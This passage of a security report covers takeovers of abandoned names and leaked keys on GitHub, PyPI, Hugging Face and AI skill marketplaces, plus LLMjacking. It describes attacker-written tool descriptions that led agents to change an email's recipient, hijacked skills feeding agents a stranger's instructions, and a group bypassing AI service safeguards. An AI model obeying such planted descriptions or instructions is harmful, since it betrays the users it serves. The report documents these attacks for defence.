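The researchers checked whether a stranger could claim each of the 236 abandoned addresses that redirected to a project with at least 100 stars, which are marks of interest from other users. They registered the old account names by hand, then typed each repository's old name into GitHub's form for creating a new one, which shows whether GitHub has retired the name. They stopped before creating anything, so the redirects kept working. A stranger could have claimed 186 of the addresses (79%). Of 9,212 iPhone apps, 80 contained exposed libraries, and the Android versions of three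 of those 80 had more than 100 million installations each.

The result was different for Go, a programming language whose projects refer to libraries by web address. Schmidt and colleagues collected the libraries used by popular Go projects, which came from 4,520 GitHub accounts. Thirty of the account names were available, but GitHub had retired the relevant repository names under all but seven. In *Hijackable Go Module Repositories*, Baines had found far more, over 9,000 repositories exposed by changed usernames and over 6,000 by deleted accounts. His count covers the whole Go system, while Schmidt's team looked only at libraries that popular projects use.

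Go tools normally download libraries through a central server that keeps copies, so a deleted library still works and its users may not notice that the owner has gone. Schmidt's team suspects, but did not test, that these copies also keep GitHub's download counts low, so that GitHub doesn't retire some widely used names.

Li and Gao looked for the same weakness in directories of tool servers for AI agents. Four of the directories they studied mostly link to GitHub repositories and do not check afterwards whether the owner has changed.

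| Study | What it searched | Old account name available | Takeover possible after checking for retired names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aqua Security | 1.25 million repository names from 2019 | 36,983 repositories | Not checked |
| Schmidt and colleagues, iPhone libraries | 83,632 repositories | 5,056 repositories | 186 of the 236 most popular |
| Schmidt and colleagues, Go libraries | 4,520 accounts | 30 accounts | 7 accounts |
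| Li and Gao | Four directories of agent tool servers | 212 cases after deletion, 304 after renaming | Not checked |

Li and Gao's totals add up the counts from the four directories, so a server listed in two of them may be counted twice. In 139 of the 304 renaming cases, the developer had also resubmitted the server under the new account. The directory then listed the server twice, and a user who picked the older entry would be relying on the exposed name.

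A stranger who took over a tool server's repository could influence an agent without any malicious code. The program running the agent gives the language model a written description of each tool, and the model uses these descriptions to decide what to do. In Li and Gao's experiments, a description written by an attacker could make the model change the recipient of an email the user had asked it to send. This worked in most combinations of model and program they tried, although one program, Claude Desktop, sometimes blocked it.

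There is little evidence so far that this has happened to listed servers. In the data behind *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, only 12 names disappeared from a different directory and came back with changed content, and their original owners may have made those changes.

### Deleted Python packages

*Revival Hijack*, a 2024 investigation by the software company JFrog, reports that when owners deleted packages from PyPI, the names immediately became available to any other user. In a test with its own package, JFrog published version 1.0.0 from one account, deleted the package and published version 4.0.0 under the same name from a second account. Python's installer presented the second package as an ordinary update to the first and gave no warning that the publisher had changed.

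JFrog counted about 120,000 deleted package names that anyone could claim. It removed spam and malicious packages and kept only those with more than 100,000 downloads or more than six months of activity, which left over 22,000. Owners delete an average of 309 packages a month, sometimes because another library has made the package unnecessary or because they can no longer maintain it.

In May 2024, JFrog claimed more than 60 of the most downloaded deleted package names and filled them with empty packages. Three months later, these had been downloaded almost 200,000 times. One package, jaydebeapi3, accounted for 178,359 of the downloads because a popular programming tool was still recommending it five years after its deletion. Some downloads may have come from mirrors that copy every new release, as many did for ctx. But JFrog gave its packages a very low version number so that existing installations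 would not update to them. An attacker would choose a high number and reach those users too.

JFrog thinks malicious code would have run after the vast majority of the downloads. It could not measure this because its packages contained no code to send data back.

One attacker had already used this method on pingdomv3, a package that connected Python programs to a website-monitoring service. Its developer stopped updating it after April 2020, published a final version on 27 March 2024 that asked people to stop using it, and deleted the project on 30 March. Almost immediately, a new account called Jinnis claimed the name and published a version with the same code, describing it as a redevelopment.

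On 12 April, Jinnis released an update that checked whether it was running on Jenkins, a system that companies use to automatically build and test software. If so, the update fetched more code from a server and ran it. JFrog's scanners detected the update the same day. The server returned nothing when JFrog contacted it, so the attacker's aim is unknown. JFrog does not say how many victims there were. PyPI removed every version and banned the name.

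The new owner first published a harmless copy, so a user who inspected the package in the first two weeks after the takeover would have found nothing wrong. The original developer had responsibly warned users and then removed the old code, but the removal made the name available.

JFrog argued that PyPI should never release a used name. PyPI replied that its users had discussed such a change since 2022 without reaching a conclusion, that it warned owners before deletion, and that nobody could replace a published version.

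### Deleted authors on Hugging Face

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the research group Unit 42, examines the same problem for AI models. On Hugging Face, anyone can register the name of a deleted author account. If a company transfers its models to another organisation, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names, as GitHub does. If the company then deletes its old account, as it might after a merger, a stranger can register the name and upload a model with the old title, which ends the redirect.

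A replacement model can run a stranger's code, as could the model that Hadad swapped in during an upload. Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud platforms that let customers run a Hugging Face model of their choice on the platform's machines.

Google's Vertex AI platform marks the models it has verified as deployable. Saraf and Balassiano found several verified models whose authors' accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. They registered one of the author names and uploaded a model with the same title, containing code that opened a connection back to their servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained control of the container it ran in, a closed-off part of a machine with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

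They repeated the attack on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which also listed models from authors whose accounts had been deleted. This gave them the permissions of the deployed model's endpoint, the service that answers requests to the model, and so initial access to the customer's Azure environment.

The researchers removed the harmful code after each demonstration. While it was online, any other customer who deployed the model would also have received it, so this test was riskier than Schmidt's, which did not involve creating the repositories.

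Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. That should prevent most takeovers through Vertex AI, but the scans would miss a name that a stranger claimed before they began or between two scans. PyPI's checks for expired email domains have a similar gap. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describe no specific fix by either and say the risk remains.

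Researchers found thousands of open-source projects, including some well-known ones, that referred to model names someone else could claim. They do not say how many projects they searched, so the share is unknown.

Hugging Face also hosts small AI applications, which other websites can embed in their pages. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) reports 5,069 deletions of these applications in 30 days of monitoring in spring 2025. If someone else claims the name of a deleted application, websites that still embed it may show their visitors the new owner's application.

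### Skills for AI agents

A skill is a package of instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. Each has a file that explains in ordinary language what the skill does and when to use it, and some add scripts for the agent to run. For *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. Three of the researchers had also worked on the CocoaPods study.

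The marketplace ClawHub stores and distributes skills itself. The other two, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, mainly list skills from other people's GitHub repositories, and their installation tools download each skill from there. Publishers need no account at Skills.sh, which lists a skill when someone installs it with the site's tool. If a skill's author renames their GitHub account, the old listing keeps working through GitHub's redirect, but a stranger who claims the old name can replace the skill.

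The researchers looked for listings that depended on abandoned account names. To test each one, they registered the old account name and entered the old repository name into GitHub's form, but did not create the repository. This showed whether a stranger could have created it, while users continued to receive the genuine skill. Afterwards the researchers kept the account names so that nobody else could take them.

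They found 121 skills that led to seven repositories open to takeover. Skills.sh listed 77 of the skills, from five repositories, and SkillsDirectory listed 44, from the other two. The most popular of the seven repositories had 159 stars. Download counts were available only for Skills.sh, where the median for the exposed skills was 25 and the highest was 2,032.

The two marketplaces listed about 112,600 skills, so roughly one in a thousand was exposed. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers had to register accounts by hand and checked only repositories with at least five stars. They report no case of an attacker using the method. The problem could grow, though, since some 21,800 listed skills were no longer at the stated place in their repositories when the researchers tried to collect them.

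Scanning skills for malicious content would not reveal this weakness, because an exposed skill is harmless until someone takes it over. The scanners were also unreliable. On Skills.sh, individual scanners flagged between 4% and 27% of skills, and all five scanners flagged only 33 of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one. When the researchers compared 2,887 flagged cases with the projects the skills came from, only 15 still looked suspicious.

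A stranger who took over one of these skills would reach agents that installed or re-downloaded it afterwards. An abandoned agent with its own saved copy would not be affected, but one that downloaded its skills at every start would follow the stranger's instructions. Holzbauer's team reported the problem to the marketplaces and recommended that they distribute the skills themselves, as ClawHub does.

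### Pinning

Users can protect themselves by pinning, or specifying exactly which copy of a file a program should fetch, but how much protection this gives depends on what they specify.

- A version number is enough if the platform prevents anyone from reusing it. PyPI says that it does, so a program that asks for one exact version of a deleted package should get an error instead of a stranger's file.
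- A tag is a label, such as "v2.1", that a repository's owner attaches to one state of the code. The owner can move it, and a stranger who re-creates the repository can attach the same label to different code.
- A commit hash is a hash that covers a repository's saved files and their history. GitHub and Hugging Face both use such hashes, and a stranger's different files would not match, so the request fails.

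If a developer has pinned a file's hash, a takeover leads to a failed download. Pinning does not restore the missing file, and it doesn't help someone who first chooses the file after the takeover. It can also fail during updates, when the developer expects the contents to change and may pin the new owner's version by mistake.

Of the 5,137 CocoaPods libraries that relied on abandoned GitHub addresses, only 49 (0.95%) were protected by a commit hash in at least one version, and 33 (0.64%) in every version. None of the 80 affected apps used a protected version. Among projects on GitHub, Schmidt's team found 671 that used the exposed libraries without protection and only two that a hash protected. These rates may not apply to other software, since developers who leave old addresses in their listings may also be less careful about specifying hashes.

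The researchers did not ask developers why they had not pinned, but the tools are part of the reason. Hugging Face's library fetches the latest version of a model unless the developer specifies another. Pinning also blocks security fixes until someone changes the hash. Apple discourages pinning to a commit hash in its package manager for apps.

Some tools also pin less firmly than they appear to. CocoaPods records a checksum for each library but calculates it from the library's listing, not its code, so the checksum stays the same if a stranger replaces the code. Apple's package manager records the commit hash behind a tag, but if someone moves the tag, the next build accepts the new hash.

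Platforms can reduce the need for pinning. Rust's package library, crates.io, stores the packages itself and ties each one to its publisher's original GitHub account, so a stranger who registers the account's old name can't take over its packages. Maven Central also stores its packages, though some of its namespaces depend on domains that have expired. Since July 2026, npm's installer has refused by default to fetch packages directly from GitHub or other web addresses.

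For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend checking a model and then keeping a copy in storage that the user controls. A program that uses the copy keeps working even if the original disappears. If that storage is a bucket, the program should still check the copy's hash, because a stranger may be able to claim the bucket's name if the bucket is deleted.

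## Which rules keep strangers from claiming retired names?

A rule about who may claim a retired name can protect everyone who still relies on it, including people whose software nobody maintains, whereas a hash protects only the users who set one up. Some issuers of names impose a quarantine period, during which nobody else can claim a released name. Others never reissue names, and a few make them available immediately.

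Issuers also differ on what releases a name. Phone numbers and Ethereum names, like domains, become available again when the owner stops paying, whereas a GitHub account or Python package keeps its name until someone deletes or renames it. GitHub refuses requests for usernames that only look inactive, although it considers trademark complaints. If an owner disappears, this policy probably does more to keep strangers from taking the name than any waiting period.

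### The rules in 2026

| Name | Withheld for | Claimable by | Exceptions | Last changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains under generic endings such as .com | 35 days after deletion | The former owner for 30 days, anyone after 35 | Names sold at auction before deletion | February 2024 |
| US phone numbers | 45 to 90 days (residential), 45 to 365 days (business) | The phone company's next customer | None stated | July 2020 |
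| Amazon buckets, shared names | No wait | Any customer in the same group of regions | Names that AWS has blocked, such as those watchTowr found | Unchanged in 2026 |
| Amazon buckets, account-specific names | Permanently | Only the original account | Not offered in Bahrain or the UAE | March 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure storage | Several days, according to Unit 42 | Other organisations after the wait | None reported | Reported in 2026 |
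| Google Cloud buckets | No wait reported | Any customer | Ownership check on Vertex AI's default buckets | April 2026, for Vertex AI only |
| GitHub accounts and repositories | 90 days after deletion, no stated wait after a rename | Anyone | GitHub permanently retires the names of busy repositories | No date given |
| npm packages | 24 hours | Apparently anyone | Owners can't delete most packages that others use | January 2020 |
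| PyPI packages | No wait | Any other user | File names never return, and administrators bar some names | No recent change |
| Hugging Face authors | No wait reported | Anyone | None reported | Reported in 2025 |
| Ethereum names ending in .eth | 90 days, then 21 days at a higher price | The former owner for 90 days, then anyone who pays | None reported | 2022, when the present premium began |
| Email addresses | Permanently at Google, unknown at Yahoo and Microsoft | New customers at Yahoo and Microsoft | None reported | Reported in 2021 |

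The entries for Azure, Google Cloud, Hugging Face and the email providers come from outside researchers, not from the companies' own policies, so those companies may have changed their rules since.

ICANN's policy exempts the registries of sponsored domain endings, which serve a particular community, from the 30-day redemption period. ICANN revised the policy in 2024 to match new rules on registration data.

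Phone numbers have a maximum waiting period before reassignment as well as a 45-day minimum. According to *Reminder of 45-Day Minimum Aging Period for Numbers* (2022), from NANPA, the administrator of North American phone numbers, a phone company must reassign a residential number within 90 days and a business number within a year if it reassigns them at all. The FCC's stated reason for the 45-day minimum was to keep its database of reassigned numbers accurate, so that companies would stop calling people about a previous holder's business, rather than to prevent account takeovers.

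npm's rules go back to 2016, when a developer in a dispute over a package's name deleted everything he had published. Hayley Denbraver, in a 2025 guide to deletion policies for the Open Source Security Foundation, recounts that one of his packages, left-pad, was only about a dozen lines long but thousands of projects used it. Those projects stopped building, and npm republished the package. npm then announced that it would put a security placeholder in place of any package that had lost all its versions.

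npm's current policy mentions only a 24-hour block on reusing a deleted package's name, but it also limits which packages an owner can delete. More than 72 hours after publication, an owner can delete a package only if no other package in the registry depends on it, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and it has a single maintainer. The name of a popular package may therefore never become available to strangers.

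PyPI lets owners delete any package but warns them that another user may then take the name. *Delete an existing project on pypi and then create one* quotes the warning.

### Waiting before release

A quarantine period can protect people because residual traffic may fade while nobody holds the name, and failures may alert those who still depend on it. For the failures to alert them, the name has to stop working as soon as the owner loses it.

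The Ethereum Name Service links ordinary domains to wallets and also issues its own names, such as gold.eth, each of which stands for a wallet. An owner who misses a renewal has 90 more days to renew. For the next 21 days, a buyer must pay a premium that starts at $100 million and falls to zero. A stranger who won't pay the premium therefore waits 111 days, about three times as long as for a deleted .com name. During that time, payments sent to the name still reach the old owner's wallet. Muzammil, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Panning for gold.eth*, tested popular wallet programs and found that none warned the sender that the name had expired, so a sender may not notice a problem until the money has gone to someone else.

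Between 2020 and 2023, new owners took 241,283 expired .eth names, including 20,014 on the day the premium ended. Muzammil and colleagues looked for senders who had paid a name's old owner and later paid its new one. They identified 2,633 payments, averaging about $4,700 and totaling some $12 million, that were probably meant for the old owner, though some senders may have intended to pay both.

Under the premium, drop-catchers compete on price instead of speed, so a buyer no longer needs hundreds of registrars to win a name. The premium does little to keep out buyers who want payments meant for the previous owner. Buyers took 16,092 names while it still applied. The wallets behind re-registered names had received about $70,000 on average, compared with $21,400 for a sample of expired names that nobody took.

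### How much a wait removes

If the residual traffic to a name halves every H days, the share that remains after a wait of D days is 2^(-D/H). H is an assumption because the studies of expired domains and deleted buckets counted requests but did not measure how fast they declined. The waits below are the minimum for US phone numbers, GitHub's delay after an account is deleted, and the maximum for business phone numbers.

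| Assumed H | Left after 45 days | Left after 90 days | Left after 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35% | 12.5% | 0.02% |
| 90 days | 71% | 50% | 6% |
| 365 days | 92% | 84% | 50% |

A 90-day quarantine removes most of the traffic if it halves every month, but very little if it halves once a year. With monthly halving, a year's wait removes nearly all of it. Traffic takes about 6.6 half-lives to fall to 1% of its original level, which is 199 days for a 30-day half-life and more than six and a half years for a 365-day half-life.

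The formula assumes that every sender is equally likely to stop on any given day, however long it has been sending. That may be roughly true of people, who forget a website or learn its new address. But a program with the address written into it keeps sending requests until someone updates it or switches the machine off, which can take many years if nobody maintains it.

A retired name might receive 1,000 requests a day, 900 from people whose visits halve every 30 days and 100 from programs that nobody updates. After 45 days, 418 requests a day would remain, and after a year about 100, nearly all from programs. Fitting a single half-life to the first 45 days would give about 36 days and predict less than one request a day after a year.

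Those are also the requests a malicious new holder most wants, because unmaintained software is the least likely to check what it receives. They can last for years, like the requests for the Emscripten installer, which continued for nine years.

Notices don't reach such systems reliably either. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024), a proposal to limit deletion on PyPI, describes how the maintainers of a package called codecov deleted it in April 2023 after a long period of warnings. Many users had never seen the warnings, which appeared in the logs of automatic builds, and their builds broke. The maintainers re-created the package with one new release, which still had about 1.5 million downloads a month 18 months later. Those downloads succeeded, so they don't show how long requests to a name that no longer works would continue, but they do show that people give little attention to software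 that still works.

A long quarantine can still outlast a program that runs on prepaid resources. Tidewell's agent would have kept checking its mailbox for as long as its server ran, so its traffic would not have faded during a quarantine. But the hosting company wiped the server on 31 January, 260 days after the registrar deleted Tidewell's domain on 16 May. If the registry had withheld the name for a year, the buyer would have acquired it too late to capture the agent.

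### Never reissuing a name

Denbraver calls it best practice for a package library never to reuse a name. If a deleted package's name can't be registered again, a stranger can't use it to take over the package. The quarantine formula no longer matters either, because software that requests the name gets the same error after ten years as on the first day.

The burden of keeping retired names out of use depends on how many names the issuer has. US customers give up 35 million phone numbers each year, out of about 1.8 billion possible numbers, so permanent retirement would use them all up in roughly 50 years, even if every one were free today. Quarantine also takes numbers out of use. At that rate, a 45-day wait keeps about 4.3 million idle at any time, and a one-year wait would keep 35 million idle.

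Package names are much less scarce. At the deletion rate JFrog measured, PyPI would retire about 3,700 names a year, or half a per cent of the number of packages it held in 2026. Some would be short, memorable names that other developers want, but PyPI would not run out of names.

According to GitHub's *Personal account reference*, when an owner deletes an account, GitHub permanently retires the combined account and repository name of any public repository that people copied more than 100 times in the previous week, that GitHub's automation service, Actions, used more than 100 times that week, or that contains a tool listed in GitHub's Marketplace. GitHub's *Username reference* gives the same thresholds for renamed accounts. GitHub also retires the name of a public container image (a packaged program ready to run) if it has reached 5,000 total downloads.

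A one-week count can miss a library that developers fetch only occasionally. This is probably part of the reason Schmidt's team could have claimed most of the popular iPhone library addresses it checked. GitHub retires only the combination of account name and project name, so a stranger can still take the account name and publish other projects under it.

Retirement can also lock out the rightful owner. In *The repository tanuj1811 has been retired and cannot be reused*, Sharma describes changing a GitHub username, changing it back after old links caused trouble, and then being unable to use the repository's former name. GitHub can't safely exempt anyone who holds the old username automatically, because a stranger who had taken over the username would also qualify.

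A library can get almost the same protection by limiting deletion, because no one else can claim a name while its project still exists. Woodruff and Challande proposed that PyPI let owners delete files only within 72 hours of uploading them. Of the 13 package libraries they compared, nine already restricted deletion. Under their rule, the developer of pingdomv3 could not have deleted the project, which had releases from 2020, so the attacker could not have claimed its name.

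They withdrew the proposal in September 2025, after discussion made clear that Python's formal proposal process was not necessarily the right place to set PyPI's policy. The withdrawal did not settle whether the idea was good. They had preferred a time limit to npm's ban on deleting packages that others depend on, because PyPI can't reliably tell which packages depend on which, and because strangers can abuse such a ban. By the end of 2023, someone had published a package called "everything" that depended on every public npm package, which prevented owners from deleting their packages.

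Owners can retire a package more safely by deprecating it than by deleting it. On npm, a deprecated package stays in place and shows a warning at every download. Owners can also "yank" a release, so that installers skip it unless a user asks for that exact version. In both cases the owner keeps the name. The main remaining risk is that an attacker takes over the owner's account, as happened with ctx, whose owner had never deleted anything.

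### Putting the account number in the name

AWS now reserves some bucket names to a single account. These names end with the customer's 12-digit account number, the region and the letters "an". According to AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets*, AWS rejects any other account that tries to create one. A stranger who guesses the name before the bucket exists still can't register it, so this design would also have stopped the squatting attack that Hadad demonstrated on Vertex AI.

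The feature ends squatting only for new buckets, according to heise's *AWS S3*. A company can set an account policy that requires its staff to use the new kind of bucket. This would help with future buckets, but the old programs that watchTowr observed would still request the old names.

The design uses up few scarce names, because two customers can use the same words with different account numbers. It makes names longer, leaving customers in one large US region 37 characters to choose themselves. It also ties the address to the account, so if a company sells one product line, the buyer can't re-create the bucket under the same name in its own account. The buyer must either take over the old account or change every program that uses the address. The design doesn't stop someone who steals the account's credentials from controlling everything in it.

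### Checking ownership again

The fourth design allows a name to pass to a new owner and relies on other systems to detect the change. For example, PyPI checks daily for expired email domains, and an AWS option makes a request fail if the bucket belongs to an unexpected account.

Under the FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2019), a shared database records the date each phone number was last permanently disconnected. A company that knows when a customer gave it a number can compare the two dates. If the disconnection came later, the number may belong to someone else. The 45-day quarantine before reassignment allows time for the disconnection to reach the database before a new customer gets the number.

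Repeated checks don't use up any names, and legitimate buyers can use a name immediately. But everyone who relies on a name has to check it, and unmaintained software will never gain a check it didn't start with. Checks also miss some changes, as PyPI's do when a registrar sells a domain before deletion. Quarantine and permanent retirement work better for old software because the issuer can apply them without any change to the software.

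### The case for reuse

Strict rules also obstruct people with good reasons to want an old name. A developer in *Stop Allowing deleting things from PyPI?* says their three largest projects, including the packaging tool Hatch, all took names that someone else had registered first. Each time, the developer checked that the old package had almost no downloads, asked its owner, and arranged a time for the deletion. Stanley (2020), in *Relinquishing the libra project on PyPI*, records a similar case in which a package's former developers agreed to delete it so that someone else could use its name.

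Both examples show that handing over a name by deletion is risky, because any other user can take the name until the new owner uploads something. The Hatch developer mentions having to rush when an owner replied that the deletion had already happened. In 2018 npm's staff wrongly removed a legitimate user's packages as spam. They restored the packages soon afterwards, but InfoQ (2018) reports that other people had already published packages under some of the same names. Those replacements turned out to be harmless.

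The safer way to transfer a name is for the old owner to add the new one to the project and then leave. In *Are the names for deleted projects retained on pypi?*, a maintainer agreed to let another developer take over a name, but deleted the project instead of adding the developer as an owner. The developer then could not upload under the name, apparently because PyPI was withholding it, and had to ask the administrators for help.

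A transfer requires the owner to respond. If the owner doesn't, the issuer has to decide whether to let someone else revive the project. Langa (2017) drafted rules for such conflicts on PyPI in *Package Index Name Retention*, and explained in *RFC 2* that PyPI should remove an abandoned project to free its name only if download figures indicate that nobody uses it. This condition is sensible because it releases the names that can do the least harm. However, download counts are imperfect evidence because mirrors inflate them and, as Woodruff and Challande point out, a small but critical package may have few downloads.

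Even an honest new owner of an expired name can receive traffic meant for the previous owner. Someone who seems to represent Gnosis, a cryptocurrency project, paid about $12,000 for the expired name gno.eth, which an unrelated person had once registered for $735. The buyer had an obvious reason to want the name, but Muzammil and colleagues point out that people who used to pay the earlier owner might still send money to it.

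## How long do forgotten keys and dormant accounts stay usable?

A quarantine period works on names because a released name has no holder until the issuer assigns it to someone. A key has no such gap, because anyone with a copy can use it while it remains valid. When Tidewell closed, its language-model key still worked, and anyone who found the copy in the public repository could have used it the same day. Several strangers and the company's own agent could have used it at the same time.

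An owner is also less likely to notice a stolen key than a lost domain. When a company loses its domain, its website goes down, but a stolen key keeps working for its owner, who may learn of the theft only from a bill.

A key stops working when someone revokes it, when it expires or when the account behind it closes. Once the owner has disappeared, only the provider is left to revoke it. A paid account usually closes some time after payments stop, but a free one can stay open until the provider clears out unused accounts.

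### How many leaked keys still work

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scans every public commit (saved change) on GitHub for secrets that developers have written into their code. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024 and the largest annual rise the company has recorded. The number of commits rose faster, by 42.7%, so the average commit contained slightly fewer secrets than in 2024.

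The number of secrets for AI services grew much faster, by 81% to 1,275,105, including 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. GitHub's filter blocks recognisable keys before they become public, but GitGuardian says such protection inevitably lags behind new providers.

Many of the secrets that scanners find no longer work, or never did. A scanner can test a key by using it to send the provider a harmless request, such as asking AWS which account the key belongs to, and seeing whether the request succeeds. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) ran this test on keys for 14 services, taken from the public code of about 10 million websites. Of some 2 million strings that looked like keys, 1,748 worked. Most of the others were never keys and only matched because GitHub's tokens resemble other codes that are common on web pages. AWS keys are easier to recognise,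 and 283 of the 1,515 candidates worked. Owners had already revoked or replaced most of the other AWS keys.

GitGuardian also retests secrets it confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and a little over 64% still worked in January 2026, three to four years after the leak. About 9% of the surviving secrets therefore stopped working during 2025. At that rate, half of those still working in January 2026 would still work more than seven years later.

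GitGuardian found that 66% of the secrets from 2023 still worked, as did 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025. Almost a quarter of the 2025 secrets had stopped working within about a year, so owners who act seem mostly to act early. Slightly fewer of the 2023 secrets still worked than of the 2022 secrets at the same age (66% versus nearly 70%). Owners may have become a little quicker to act, or the two groups may contain different mixes of services.

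### Why the 64% may mislead

GitGuardian found that 64% of the secrets leaked in 2022 that had previously tested as valid remain valid. It sometimes shortens this to 64% of the secrets leaked that year, which is wrong because most leaked secrets probably would not pass the test. GitGuardian also found 33,185 different secrets in files that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware collected from thousands of developers' machines and build servers. At least 3,760 of them, or 11%, still worked.

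The sample also leaves out secrets that are hard to test, such as passwords for private databases and keys for obscure providers. It may miss keys that providers cancel within minutes, which would make leaked keys seem to stay usable longer than they do. GitGuardian does not state how many secrets the 2022 group contained or which services they were for.

Some working keys are harmless. GitGuardian's risk model classes about 10% of valid secrets as low-impact, for example because they open an empty test account. Others may be decoys that security teams leave valid on purpose. Even so, the finding that many keys still work years after they leak is credible, because Demir and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method.

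The researchers searched archived copies of the same web pages for earlier appearances of the keys and found that the keys had been public for 12 months on average. The longest exposure was 60 months, which was as far back as they looked. A search at one moment is more likely to catch a key that stays public for years than one removed after a day, so the average for all leaked keys is probably shorter. However, the keys in the sample were still public, so their exposure had not ended.

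### What owners do after a warning

Demir and colleagues emailed the organisations responsible and reached 1,729 of 2,435. Within two weeks, the number of exposed keys their crawler found had dropped from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked had fallen only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many website owners had deleted the key from the page but left it valid, so anyone who had already collected it or found it in a web archive could still use it.

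After 172 days, 660 of the 1,175 keys (56%) still worked. Owners had revoked more than half of the AWS keys within the first two weeks, but only one key for the messaging service Telegram and one for the link shortener Bitly. The researchers suggest that some owners thought deletion was enough, that some keys were unused or meant to be public, and that others were too hard to replace because several programs depended on them.

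GitGuardian considers the last reason the most important. The same key may be in a build system, several repositories, a container image and a supplier's settings, and revoking it breaks every program that uses a copy. On the machines that Shai-Hulud 2 infected, each working secret appeared in about eight places. Leaving a key active is therefore least likely to cause an outage in the short term.

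If an active company with a security team can't safely replace a key, the former founder of a closed company is unlikely to try. Abandoned keys may well make up a good part of the keys that still work, but nobody has counted them, and none of these studies separates owners who ignored a warning from owners who no longer exist.

### How quickly strangers find a key

Researchers plant decoys to measure how fast strangers find leaked keys. A decoy is a real credential for an account that contains nothing of value, and any attempt to use it alerts the researcher.

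The security company Cybenari left AWS keys in a range of public places. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports that the first attempt to use a key came after 127 seconds on GitHub, 119 on PyPI and 60 on npm. According to the Spanish blog post *Cuidado con los secretos divulgados en las nubes*, a key on the text-sharing site Pastebin was first tried after 50 minutes, keys in some other places went untried for more than a day, and nobody tried the keys on GitHub's rivals GitLab and Bitbucket. Cybenari planted only one key in each place, according to prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*, a translated account of the test. The order of the places could therefore change if someone repeated the test. Cybenari could not explain the difference between GitHub and GitLab.

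Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* reports a similar time from another GitHub test. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) has a better design. Codatus put AWS keys in 75 private repositories and made each one public for a set time, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories for each length. The repositories went unnoticed for about six minutes. That is slower than in the other tests, perhaps because scanners monitor new commits more closely than old repositories made public.

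When a leaked key is used quickly, the first user may be a security company rather than a thief. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks for a security training organisation, posted decoy AWS keys on GitHub. Alerts began within minutes and soon became overwhelming, but almost all the attempts came from a single company. Security companies test keys to warn the owners or, like GitGuardian, to publish statistics, and a decoy triggers the same alert for them as for a criminal. Decoy experiments therefore measure how soon anyone tries a key, and the first criminal may try it later.

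The provider sometimes reaches the owner first. *What Happened When One of My AWS Keys Was Leaked* (2019), a developer's account, describes a workshop whose participants received temporary AWS keys with limited permissions. One participant published a key on GitHub by mistake, and the developer reports that AWS phoned within minutes.

Strangers test keys within minutes of them appearing on GitHub, yet many exposed keys still work years later. Some were probably never worth stealing. Others may be in places that fewer people search, such as the website code that Demir and colleagues examined. Thieves may also be using some so little that the owners have not noticed.

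### Stolen access to AI models

For years, thieves usually profited from a stolen cloud key by renting servers at the victim's expense. Access to a language model is easier to sell. The thief doesn't have to set anything up, each request is billed to the victim, and customers who can't or won't buy access themselves will pay for it.

The security company Sysdig named the use of stolen credentials to access AI models LLMjacking. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (Sysdig, 2024) describes several months of such attacks on Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers AWS customers models from several companies. Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests, including 61,000 within three hours on 11 July 2024, an average of five to six per second.

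About 95% of the prompts were role-play, mostly sexual, in which a user chats with the model as if it were a fictional character. One user was a student at a Russian university working on a degree project about chatbots. Western companies had restricted their services in Russia, and Sysdig thinks the student used a bot outside the country that passed his prompts on. Sysdig could read only the prompts of attackers who left the victim's logging switched on. Others checked the logging first and stayed away, or switched it off, so the more careful criminals are missing from the sample.

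Sysdig estimates that a thief could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day with an older Claude model and over $100,000 a day with Claude 3 Opus, the most expensive model it considered. These are worst-case estimates, not amounts anyone paid.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139. The group collected Microsoft customers' credentials from public sources, used them to enter accounts with AI services, altered the services to bypass their safeguards and resold the access. It also supplied instructions for producing sexual images of celebrities and others without consent. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024, obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on, and later named four defendants, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers alleged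 that one of the group's services had more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft doesn't confirm the number.

A key can also gain new access long after its owner publishes it. For more than a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Google Maps were not secrets, and developers put them openly in their web pages. Leon reports in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that the same keys could later give access to Gemini, Google's AI model, if someone had enabled it in the same project. Leon's team at Truffle Security scanned millions of websites and found nearly 3,000 such keys, including some of Google's own. Anyone who copied one could use Gemini at the owner's expense and read the owner's uploaded files.

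The owners of these keys had not been careless by the rules of the time, and the keys became dangerous without any new leak. Google later closed the gap in stages. It began blocking dormant keys on 7 May 2026 and, as it announced, stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini on 19 June. According to Truffle Security, Google also planned to end support for this kind of key by September and replace it with one that works only for Gemini by default.

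Customers have posted on Google's forum and elsewhere about large bills. Their claims are unverified, and people who recovered their money quickly had less reason to post.

| Source | Key | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* | A software company's Gemini key, apparently stolen | $82,314 in 48 hours, compared with about $180 in a usual month |
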